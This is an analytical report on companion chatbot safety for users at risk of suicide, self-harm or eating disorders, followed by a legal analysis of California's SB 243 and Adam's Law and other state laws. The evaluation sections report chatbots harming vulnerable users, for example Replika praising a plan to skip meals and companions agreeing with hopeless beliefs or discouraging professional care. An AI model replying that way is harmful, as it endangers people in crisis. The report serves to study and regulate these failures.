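*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 companion chatbots with 10 general assistants. A researcher had three conversations with each chatbot, posing in turn as a teenager with suicidal thoughts, one who had been sexually assaulted and one with a substance-use problem. Two paediatricians rated the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced each one.

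| Rating | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 10 (22%) | 25 (83%) |
| Recognised that the user needed more care | 18 (40%) | 27 (90%) |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 5 (11%) | 22 (73%) |

In at least 13 companion conversations, the chatbot recognised that the teenager needed more care but didn't name anywhere to get it. This suggests that detection wasn't the only problem, although the ratings can't show whether those apps had a separate referral system. Each chatbot had only one conversation per scenario, so the totals are more reliable than any single app's result. Brewster also told Science News that the study didn't compare the chatbots with clinicians, which makes it hard to judge the overall quality of the chatbots' advice.

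The researchers analysed the data between March and July 2025, before Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors. They reported results by type of chatbot, not by app, so readers can't tell which companions have improved.

#### Tests with longer conversations

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation* tested Replika with nine simulated users in 25 risky scenarios. The users included people with depression, eating disorders and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). A language model labelled 15.2% of 1,674 replies as harmful. The rate varied enormously by scenario:

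- Active suicidal thoughts: 0%
- Passive suicidal thoughts: 6.2%
- Withdrawing from other people: 46.9%
- Drinking or drug use by users with PTSD: 56.2%
- Making up for eating, for example by skipping meals: 62.5%

In one exchange, a user felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing the next day. Replika praised the user for taking responsibility and promised to support the plan.

The labels disagreed with a human's on about 13% of the 250 exchanges the researchers checked, so the overall rate is uncertain. The percentages for individual scenarios also seem to come from only about 32 replies each. Even so, a gap between 0% and more than 50% is too large to dismiss. The gap would make sense if Replika had specific protections for suicide and relied on the model's general behavior for everything else, but the study judged only replies and can't confirm this. The same scenarios produced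 a harmful-reply rate of 35.7% on Character.AI, across 1,586 replies.

The newest test of the live apps is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, by Singapore's media regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI. Between May and July 2026, simulated users held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general chatbots. The six users ranged from teenagers to an elderly widow. Each had one version with suicidal thoughts and another with a suicide plan, and the researchers kept ten runs of each version with each chatbot.

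GPT-5.4 labelled harmful behaviour in each reply, such as agreeing with a hopeless belief or discouraging professional care. The table shows the share of conversations with at least five such labels.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, three characters | 85–93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% |
| Replika | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% |
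| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% |

The study reports crisis-referral coverage of 5.4% for the companion apps and 82.9% for the general chatbots. The grading covered the chatbots' turns, so the 5.4% may leave out notices an app displayed elsewhere on the screen. Grok detected the risk in 85% of its conversations but still did about as badly as the companions. Detecting a crisis is therefore not enough if the reply is unsafe.

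Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but their review doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same developer as GPT-5.5, one of the safest products in the results. Even so, labelling errors would have to be very large to explain the gap between 10% and 85%.

The two studies seem to have conflicting results for Replika. The first found no harmful replies to active suicidal thoughts, while the second found an average of 18 harmful behaviours in conversations about a suicide plan. The first gave each reply a single yes-or-no label, while the second could count several behaviours in the same reply, including milder ones such as minimising the user's distress. The scripts also differed, and companies update these apps without publishing version numbers. The first study's finding of no harmful replies doesn't prove that an operator's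 suicide safeguards work.

According to the Singapore study, its data can't show whether system prompts, training, product design or other controls caused the failures. Character.AI told eSafety in 2025 that referrals for adults depended on a term list. That could explain why so few appeared, but confirming it would require Character.AI's logs.

### What only the operator can measure

Stamatis and colleagues' study of Ash shows what an operator can learn from its own records. Ash isn't a companion app, and four of the six researchers work for its maker, but a companion company could use the same method. The researchers used a language model to screen 20,000 real sessions from September and December 2025 for possible suicide or self-harm risk. The model flagged 800 sessions, of which Ash's safety classifier had already flagged 456. That left 344 for clinicians to read.

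The clinicians confirmed risk in 80 of the 344. Ash's chat model had provided crisis resources in 77 of those 80, even though the classifier had missed them. The remaining three involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one of them, the chat model had calmed the user down without giving a hotline number.

MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports this as three misses in 800, or 0.38%. But the 800 include 264 sessions that clinicians judged not to involve risk, so at most 536 were true cases. The classifier alone therefore missed at least 15%, and the two layers together missed at least 0.6%. If the chat model had failed on the same sessions as the classifier, the combined rate would have stayed at 15% or more. Ash's chat model clearly made up for most of the classifier's misses, at least in the sessions that the language model flagged. A companion chatbot may not do as well after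 weeks of role-playing a tragic lover.

Clinicians also read 600 sessions chosen at random. Six involved risk, and Ash had provided resources in all six. From this, the researchers calculate that failures probably affect no more than 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved risk, so Ash could miss half of those and the failure rate would still be within that limit.

A companion operator can track several measures that outsiders can't see.

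| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per 1,000 conversations, for each layer | A layer that stopped working after an update | It also changes when users or thresholds change |
| Share of flags that reviewers confirm | Over-flagging | It says nothing about missed cases |
| Missed cases found by human review | Language that the detectors don't recognise | A small sample may contain no cases at all |
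| Confirmed cases that only one layer caught | Whether the layers cover for each other | It leaves out cases that every layer missed |
| Messages between the first sign of risk and the first referral | Help that arrives too late | Reviewers may disagree about the first sign |
| Referrals that users tap or follow | Notices that people ignore | A tap doesn't prove that the user reached anyone |

The operator should calculate these separately for adults and minors, for each language, and for voice and text, because a good overall average could hide a complete failure in voice mode. The operator should also repeat the calculations after every model update, since a new model may phrase dangerous content in ways that the existing filter doesn't detect.

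### Why a count of referrals isn't enough

Counting referrals is easy, but the total doesn't show who received them. Suppose three services each have 100,000 users, 500 of whom are at risk, and each service counts a user only once.

| Service | Referrals | Users at risk referred | Other users referred | Users at risk missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 450 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 500 | 100 | 400 | 400 |
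| C | 5,000 | 450 | 4,550 | 50 |

A and B report the same number of referrals, but A reaches 90% of the users at risk and B reaches only 20%. C reports ten times as many referrals as A but reaches no more of the users at risk. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that C was the most careful service or had the most distressed users.

Dividing by the number of users doesn't help, because all three services are the same size. To tell them apart, the operator needs human reviewers to read a sample of the conversations that led to referrals and a sample of those that didn't. The first sample would show that 90% of A's referrals went to users at risk, compared with 20% of B's and 9% of C's. The second sample would have to be large, because missed cases are rare among users who get no referral.

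## What California requires of companion chatbot operators

SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. From 1 July 2027, it requires operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they showed. A second law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces SB 243's rules for minors. Both laws require operators to guard against certain harms but let them choose nearly all of the technology they use to do so.

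### Which chatbots SB 243 covers

*Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The operator is whoever makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California.

The law's definition of a companion chatbot doesn't depend on the designer's purpose, though some summaries make it sound narrower. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026), for example, describes the covered chatbots as "designed to engage users" socially. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that the definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), gives ChatGPT and Gemini as examples.

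SB 243 exempts three kinds of product:

- bots used only for customer service, internal business work, research or technical help;
- video-game characters that can talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- stand-alone voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship and aren't likely to provoke an emotional response.

The word "only" could greatly narrow the exemptions. Before Newsom signed the bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens On Many Companies* (2025) that a brand's chatbot might lose the exemption if it also checked in on customers and encouraged them. Similarly, a game character that will discuss the player's bad day at school is outside the video-game exemption.

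### The duties and the layers they affect

An operator must tell users that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. An app that already makes this obvious may not need a separate notice for adults, and the law sets no schedule for repeating the notice to them.

California requires an operator to prevent its companion chatbot from engaging with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for keeping the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. This requirement covers users of all ages.

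| Duty under SB 243 | Layer | What the operator chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users the chatbot isn't human, if they might be misled | On-screen notice | The wording, and when to show it |
| Maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content | Fine-tuning, system prompt or output filter | Which of these to use |
| Refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Detector and crisis referral | The detector, its threshold and the crisis service |
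| Use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" | Detector and human review | The methods |
| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | On-screen notice | The wording |
| Publish details of the protocol | Outside the chat system | How much detail to give |
| Report to the state each year | Records | How to log referrals |

SB 243 doesn't mention classifiers, thresholds or training methods. One company could use a term list, and another could have a large language model read every conversation. This flexibility avoids tying operators to outdated technology, but it also leaves unclear how many at-risk users a detector may miss.

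Operators must send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which must post data from them online. Each report contains the number of referral notices in the previous calendar year and the operator's protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts and restricting the chatbot's replies. The law allows nothing else in the report, so it leaves out the results of the suicidal ideation measurements that operators must make and has no obvious place for the number of users or the detector's miss rate.

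The first reports, due in 2027, will cover 2026. An operator that didn't start logging its referrals in January 2026 may be unable to report an accurate count.

### A sample protocol

The following protocol, for an invented company, would probably satisfy SB 243:

1. A term list and a classifier check every typed or transcribed message for suicidal thoughts and self-harm.
2. If either one flags a message, the app shows a panel with buttons to call or text 988.
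3. The system prompt tells the companion not to encourage self-harm or describe methods, and an output filter blocks replies that do.
4. The app logs the date of each panel without the user's name.
5. Every three months, clinicians read a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations and compare their judgements with the classifier's.
6. The company describes these steps on its website.

The law doesn't clearly require all of this. A company with a short list of terms, a hotline notice, one line in its system prompt and a paragraph on its website could argue that these measures count as a protocol. Mondaq's *Is Your Chatbot Too Friendly?* interprets the minimum as interrupting or restricting the harmful content and pointing the user to crisis services. The company's protocol would be hardest to defend under the requirement for evidence-based methods, whose meaning is disputed.

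Even the better protocol leaves some legal questions open. SB 243 doesn't define "suicidal ideation", so it isn't clear whether "I don't want to be here any more" requires a referral. It also doesn't specify what to do when a user writes a suicidal character's lines. Showing the panel in both cases is the safer choice.

It is also unclear whether every missed user is a violation. An operator may comply by maintaining a reasonable protocol, even if its detector sometimes fails, or it may break the law each time someone expresses suicidal thoughts and gets no referral. The first reading fits the text better, because the duty is to maintain a protocol. On the second reading, the earlier hypothetical detector, which missed 150 users at risk in a week, would lead to at least $150,000 in damages for that week if each user could prove an injury. A protocol that misses most users would be hard to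 defend on either reading.

The law is also unclear about what a companion may say about suicide. Operators must report their protocols for prohibiting a "companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". Taken literally, this would stop a companion from asking whether a user is thinking about suicide, which is often the right question. It would also rule out the crisis referrals that the law requires, so the more sensible reading is that operators must prevent harmful replies but can still allow supportive ones.

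SB 243 doesn't require human review, an alert to a relative or a call to emergency services. An operator can show the same user the same hotline number every day for months and still comply.

### Lawsuits under SB 243

Someone who suffers an "injury in fact" because of a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal costs and damages. The damages are the person's actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't create fines or give a regulator its own enforcement powers.

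No lawsuit or enforcement action under SB 243 seems to have attracted wide attention by December 2026, though less prominent cases may exist. The Raine family sued before the law existed. Plaintiffs have little public evidence because operators don't have to publish error rates and the first annual reports are months away.

### How Adam's Law changes the rules for minors

Under SB 243, an operator has three extra duties to users it knows are minors. It must tell them they are talking to an AI. It must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. An operator that never learns its users' ages owes these duties to few users, because it knows of few minors.

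In 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept minors from chatbots foreseeably capable of specified harms, because he feared it could amount to a total ban. The next attempt became Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children* from Senator Steve Padilla's office, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026.

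Under the chaptered text of SB 1119, every operator must either determine each user's age or give all users the protections meant for children. An operator that determines age must first use the signal that devices send under the Digital Age Assurance Act. If that isn't possible, for example because the user is in a web browser, the operator must use the age standard in SB 976, California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds.

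Eichen and Leong report that the attorney general's proposed regulations under SB 976 would accept facial analysis, identity documents and cryptographic checks as proof of age, but not self-declared ages. The regulations were due by the end of 2026. Many users will need one of these methods as a fallback at first, because older devices may not send an age signal until July 2027.

SB 976 is being challenged in court. *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court will probably hear arguments in spring 2027. A ruling against the age standard could leave chatbot operators unsure how to check browser users' ages. The newer suits by Google, Meta and TikTok challenge AB 1709, another social media law, not Adam's Law.

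Most of Adam's Law applies only to operators that admit children. An operator that excludes them needs to check ages and publish how it does so. This is much cheaper than building a children's version, so other companion companies may follow Character.AI in closing open-ended chat to minors. But a 15-year-old who gets past an adults-only service's age check won't receive the children's protections.

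### The children's duties by layer

The table covers operators that admit children.

| Layer | What Adam's Law requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No use of children's personal information beyond what is necessary for the service, safety or legal duties | Whether improving the model counts as maintaining the service |
| Fine-tuning, system prompt and output filter | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot conduct | Which measures are reasonable |
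| Memory | Off by default, with exceptions for users aged 16 and 17 | What counts as an effective safeguard for older teenagers |
| Crisis detector and referral | A documented protocol and timely referrals | The detector and threshold |
| Escalation | A parent alert or a direct helpline connection when the threat is credible and imminent | How to judge the threat |
| Session limits | One hour at a time and two hours a day by default | What counts as a break between sessions |
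| Notices | Periodic reminders that the chatbot is an AI, and usage reminders | How often to show them |
| User reports | A public way to report child-safety incidents | How quickly to respond |

As under SB 243, operators can choose their own classifiers and training methods. But the default settings are far more specific than anything in SB 243, and regulators can check some of them by timing them.

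#### Memory, time and parental controls

Only a parent with a linked account can change the defaults. The operator must also let that parent block access for a child under 16, and must actively promote these controls.

Turning memory off doesn't prevent an operator from tracking danger across chats, because the law exempts information needed to keep the child safe.

Users aged 16 and 17 can continue saved conversations if the operator doesn't use them to build a lasting profile. An operator can also turn memory on by default for this group if it has controls that stop long use from weakening its safeguards, and the law gives limits on conversation length as an example. This condition is sensible because safeguards often fail late in a conversation, but the operator decides how to test whether it meets the condition until an auditor, a regulator or a court gets involved.

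Push notifications are also off by default, so a child's phone won't show messages such as "I miss you" from a companion. The June draft would have blocked notifications only during specified hours.

#### What the chatbot must not do

The 14 kinds of conduct include encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion, or discouraging the child from taking breaks. They must also prevent it from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.

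A companion chatbot could still comfort a child after an argument with a friend. Telling the child "Come to me whenever you're sad, nobody else gets it" would be much harder to defend, because it encourages reliance and claims a special understanding of the child.

Ordinary safety filters will help little with these rules because they are poor at detecting harm within a relationship. Operators will probably need to fine-tune the model or train their own filter. Training the companion on users' ratings could make it harder to follow the rule on excessive flattery.

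#### Alerts to parents

Under the final text of California's law, when an operator determines that a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, it can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to connect to 988 or a similar helpline. If it chooses a parent alert, it must tell the child, and it can't send the alert if doing so would risk serious harm to the child. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes a stricter rule, reporting that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

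Separately, an operator that knows a child has died or seriously harmed themselves based on conversations with the chatbot must notify a parent if it hasn't already done so and notification is practicable. It must also keep any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years.

Letting operators choose how to respond before that point is a serious weakness. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam Raine to help, yet under the law named after him, an operator could respond to a similar emergency with a helpline button and without alerting the child's parents.

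### The gap from January to July 2027

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's three duties to known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so those duties end when the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their replacements don't begin until 1 July. For those six months, neither law will require break reminders for minors, an AI disclosure to every known minor or SB 243's measures against sexual content. Some protections for users of all ages will continue, including the crisis protocol and the notice to anyone who might mistake the chatbot for a human. Other laws against sexual exploitation will also remain in force.

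The gap between the old duties and the new ones was probably an accident. TechNet, an industry group, had complained that the June draft would create two standards for notices to minors, and the Assembly committee suggested aligning the laws. Deleting the old duties removed the overlap, but the legislature didn't delay the deletion until the new duties began. Another bill, SB 300, would have kept the old duties and tightened the one on sexual content. It went to the Assembly's inactive file on 30 August 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026).

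The duty to determine ages or protect everyone has no delayed start, and National Law Review's *NO MORE ENDLESS SCROLLING?* also gives 1 January as its start date. But an operator that chooses to protect everyone must apply the rules in two sections that don't take effect until July. The operator could argue that it has nothing to apply before then, while a regulator could argue that choosing this option makes those rules apply sooner.

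If an operator removed a working reminder in January and built another by July, a family whose child was harmed in between couldn't base a claim under either law on the missing reminder. Most operators have little reason to do this.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | Newsom signs SB 243 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect |
| 10 September 2026 | Newsom signs Adam's Law |
| 1 January 2027 | Adam's Law takes effect, the age duty begins and SB 243's duties to known minors end |
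| 1 July 2027 | Most duties under Adam's Law begin, as does annual reporting under SB 243 |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the attorney general's public complaints system and operators' first tests of their child-safety controls with children and parents |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of large operators' existing chatbots |
| 1 January 2032 | The audit exemption for smaller operators ends |

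### Risk assessments, audits and penalties

From July 2027, an operator that lets children use its chatbots must assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed one. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe its tests and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify doing so. It must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

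One assessment can cover a group of comparable chatbots, which should help platforms with hundreds of thousands of characters. But the law doesn't specify how similar the chatbots must be. Two characters that run on the same model, such as a homework tutor and a jealous boyfriend, may carry very different risks.

Independent auditors will then check whether operators have suitable policies and follow them. Each operator must be audited every two years, and again before any substantial change that its own assessment links to greater risk to children. It must send the attorney general a summary and publish a shorter one. The act contains two versions of the audit rules, both with the same deadlines. Which version applies depends on whether a related bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027.

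Neither version sets a minimum level of safety that the chatbot must meet. An auditor must describe how the operator tested its safeguards, but an operator could follow its policy perfectly and still fail to identify many children at risk.

Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue the previous year don't need an audit until 2032. This delay almost certainly covers Nomi, which had seven employees in 2025, and probably most dedicated companion companies. The first audits will therefore mainly be of large companies that offer general assistants, although outside tests have found companion apps much less safe.

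Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could therefore cost up to $50 million.

Families can sue too, but only over certain duties, including the crisis protocol, default settings and forbidden conduct. They must prove actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress". Mondaq's *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* notes that the law doesn't define that term. The law sets no minimum payment, but a child injured because an operator had no crisis protocol can still sue under SB 243, which sets a minimum of $1,000 per violation.

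### Industry objections

TechNet argued that California was adding rules before anyone could judge whether SB 243 worked. The law's first reports weren't due until July 2027, so there was very little evidence of how it worked in practice. But those reports can't measure how many at-risk users an operator misses, and waiting for them would have delayed protections against harms that other evidence had already documented.

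TechNet's objection to the time limits is more persuasive. The definition covers many general assistants, so a 17-year-old could lose access in the middle of writing a history essay because of a rule meant for companion chatbots. A parent can raise the limit, but only by linking an account, and some parents won't do that. Limiting only role-play and emotional conversations would fit the rule's purpose better, though operators would then need to classify every conversation.

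A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce said the June draft was too vague, particularly its ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies. The legislature replaced that phrase with a rule against praise or flattery that is out of proportion to the context. This is clearer, but companies will still disagree about how much praise is proportionate, for example when a ten-year-old shares a poem. The coalition also objected to the category of severe psychological harm, which the final law kept.

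The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, objected to the cost of annual risk assessments and audits. The final law requires risk assessments only when chatbots change and audits every two years, and it exempts smaller companies from audits until 2032. It also drops the punitive damages that the coalition and TechNet had opposed. These changes leave the cost argument weak for small companies, although they must still assess risks.

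The group also warned that the sycophancy rule might violate the First Amendment. Committee staff replied that the state can restrict an AI system operating on its own, because the system has no free-speech rights. They cited a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's death, in which the judge refused to dismiss the case based on Character.AI's free-speech argument, but that case later settled and doesn't bind California courts. The staff also acknowledged legal scholars' argument that carefully crafted AI output can convey a person's own ideas. Characters written by users are a difficult case, because a user may have chosen every detail of a character's personality.

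OpenAI and Pinterest publicly supported the final law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*. OpenAI had already introduced similar restrictions in ChatGPT for Teens, so complying may be less of a burden for it than for a company whose product depends on emotional attachment.

### Objections from child-safety advocates

James Steyer of Common Sense Media called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger" after industry pressure weakened it, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. TechNet's own letter confirms that legislators removed an audit requirement from the bill. Supporters called SB 243 a first step in statements published by Senator Steve Padilla's office. Steyer's criticism was fair with regard to children, and Adam's Law addresses much of it by restoring audits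 and adding default limits.

Other advocates wanted Adam's Law to go further. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for a ban on training models on children's conversations. The final law restricts how operators use children's personal information but doesn't clearly ban training models on it. Oakland Privacy wanted the law to cover adults as well, but adults will mostly have only SB 243's protections unless their operator chooses to treat all users as children.

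The teachers' union CFT asked for a ban on programming companions to simulate friendship or affection with children. Parent Collective and the Children's Advocacy Institute wanted California to borrow from a New York bill, and the committee suggested doing so to prohibit simulated intimacy. The final law bans companions from expressing romantic interest, claiming a special relationship or encouraging emotional reliance. It still allows a companion to call itself a child's friend, which is probably enough for some children to become attached to it.

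## How other companion chatbot laws differ

Every US state with a companion chatbot law requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help, as California does. The laws differ much more on what happens after a referral, how an operator must establish a user's age, and what a companion may say to a minor.

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted 12 states with companion chatbot laws on 1 September 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. No other state seems to have joined them by December, but California and New York have each enacted another law since that count, so the 12 states now have at least 14. In August, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 enacted laws in 15 states, because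 it also counts chatbot laws in Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. The two newer laws bring that total to 18.

More laws may follow. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania's House passed a companion chatbot bill in September, though it doesn't seem to have become law.

The table covers the laws that differ most from California's, plus the rules in Australia and China.

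| Jurisdiction | Distinctive duty | Layer | In force from | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | Refer users at risk; tell every user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human | Crisis detector, referral and notices | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general |
| New York, Article 48 | Withhold 12 kinds of feature until an age check shows that the user isn't a minor | Age assurance, character, memory and replies | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general |
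| Washington, HB 2225 | Cover eating disorders in the crisis protocol | Crisis detector and referral | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general and private lawsuits |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | Intervene further if a user stays at risk after a referral | Escalation | 2027 | Private lawsuits |
| Colorado, HB 1263 | Escalate repeated or severe cases; estimate users' ages | Escalation and age assurance | 2027 | Attorney general |
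| Georgia, SB 540 | Escalate repeated or severe cases; estimate ages where sexual content is a risk | Escalation and age assurance | 2027 | Attorney general |
| Connecticut, SB 5 | Keep minors away from companions foreseeably capable of listed harms | Testing and access | 2027 | Attorney general |
| Hawaii, SB 3001 | Measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods | Crisis detector | Already in force | State authorities |
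| Australia, Age-Restricted Material Codes | Check age before supplying restricted material | Age assurance and output filter | 9 March 2026 | eSafety Commissioner |
| China, rules on human-like AI interaction | Respond to distress and dependence | Crisis detector, escalation and session limits | 15 July 2026 | Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies |

### Crisis protocols and what follows a referral

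New York's Article 47 was the first of these laws to take effect. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* reports that it covers systems designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. According to the governor's summary in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, a companion must recognise when a user may be suicidal or self-harming and quickly point them to a crisis service. Penalties go towards suicide prevention, WSHU (2025) reported.

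Washington's law extends the protocol to eating disorders. This could matter a great deal, because in the *Persona-Grounded* tests Replika did far worse on disordered eating than on active suicidal thoughts. To comply, an operator needs a separate detection category for eating disorders and a suitable referral, not just "skipping meals" added to its list of suicide terms, because a suicide hotline may not be the best service for someone with an eating disorder. Tobey and colleagues say that several states also extend their protocols to harms such as severe emotional crises or violence to others.

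Oregon, Colorado and Georgia require escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of risk. These requirements address the failure alleged in the Raine case, that ChatGPT kept offering the same kind of help to someone who had already rejected it. Oregon's wording is the most specific. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the operator must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practices and expertise.

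The additional intervention doesn't necessarily require a human reviewer. An operator could ask clinicians to design a short exchange that explores why the user hasn't called a hotline, similar to the one in the Koko trial. But showing the same panel again would be hard to defend as an additional intervention. Oregon users can also enforce the rule by suing for statutory damages, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

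Hawaii's law and California's SB 243 both require "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. In comparing these protocols, Tobey and colleagues mistakenly say that, apart from Oregon's law, only Hawaii's refers even indirectly to clinical practices. The dispute over what those methods are therefore affects operators in at least two states, including the most populous.

### Notices during a conversation

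All 12 states require operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, but the timing varies. Connecticut requires a notice every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, according to KESQ's *States are rushing to regulate AI chatbots* (2026). Gluck and Fryc's tracker lists the same intervals for Washington and Georgia, and a three-hour interval for minors in Idaho and Nebraska. In a two-and-a-half-hour conversation, a 17-year-old would therefore see two timed reminders in Connecticut and none in Idaho.

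An operator can handle different intervals with one setting. Washington's rule is harder to automate because the operator must prevent the companion from expressly claiming to be human to any user, including an adult. The companion can presumably still play a detective, but it mustn't say yes if the user steps out of the story and asks whether a person is typing. The operator will need an instruction in the system prompt and, ideally, an output filter that can recognise such a question.

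### New York's 12 barred features

Most companion chatbot laws protect minors only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. New York's Article 48 instead requires the operator to check a user's age first. Governor Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 as S.9051-B.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", so it applies to general assistants as well as companions. It exempts systems for customer service, research or technical assistance, efficiency improvements and internal business use. A customer-service or research chatbot is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics.

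The operator may provide any of 12 "unsafe AI companion features" only if the user isn't a known minor and the operator has used a permitted method to determine this. Users of unknown age must therefore get a version without these features. The table groups the features by the layer that would control them.

| Layer | What the operator may not provide |
|---|---|
| Character | Suggestions that the chatbot is a real or fictional person who is human, alive or feels human emotions; claims of a personal or professional relationship or an authority role; deception of minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature |
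| Tone of replies | Personal opinions or emotional appeals; flattery or sycophancy; unprompted questions or content about the user's emotions |
| Memory | Use of health or other personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago |
| Harmful content | Promotion or facilitation of suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse; encouragement of secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; sexually explicit content |
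| Reward | Replies that optimise engagement at the expense of safety guardrails |
| Future rules | Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general identifies them in regulations |

Each of these covers more than a list of forbidden topics. A companion that told a 15-year-old "I missed you" would suggest that it had feelings and a relationship with the user, even in a conversation about algebra.

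Until the attorney general's age rules are in force, the operator must check ages with a reasonable method that guards against evasion. It can accept a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor. It must offer more than one method, including at least one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another legal duty requires keeping it. OpenAI says that Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days, which might be too slow for New York.

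The law is more lenient when a permitted age check gives the wrong result. It defines a "covered minor" as someone the operator actually knows is under 18, so an operator has probably complied if a 16-year-old passes the check as an adult. The law firm Fox Rothschild concludes that, despite the "actual knowledge" wording, the law effectively shifts the burden towards affirmative age assurance.

Article 48 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* gives a six-month delay, but the official text contains none. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, damages, restitution, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The text doesn't specify whether a violation is one reply, one feature or one child. If a court counted each affected child as one violation, penalties for 10,000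 children could reach $250 million. The law doesn't create a right for families to sue.

#### Where the barred features conflict with crisis care

New York's rule on memory has no exception for safety. Suppose a 16-year-old mentions on Wednesday giving away a guitar, and on Friday asks who would look after their dog. A detector that connected the two chats would use personal information from an earlier session. California's Adam's Law exempts information needed to keep a child safe.

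The ban on unprompted emotional questions creates a similar problem. The best response to the question about the dog may be to ask whether the user is thinking about suicide, but an operator could reasonably worry that this goes beyond "a direct response to a user prompt". Article 48 leaves Article 47 in place, so the operator can argue that its duty to detect risk permits it to ask. The attorney general should settle this in regulations, because an operator that reads Article 48 too cautiously could miss children at risk.

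Article 48 also allows operators to provide the listed features, even those that promote self-harm, to anyone who passes the age check. The crisis protocol under Article 47 still covers adults in New York, but the 12 prohibitions don't.

### Connecticut's capability test and Colorado's age estimates

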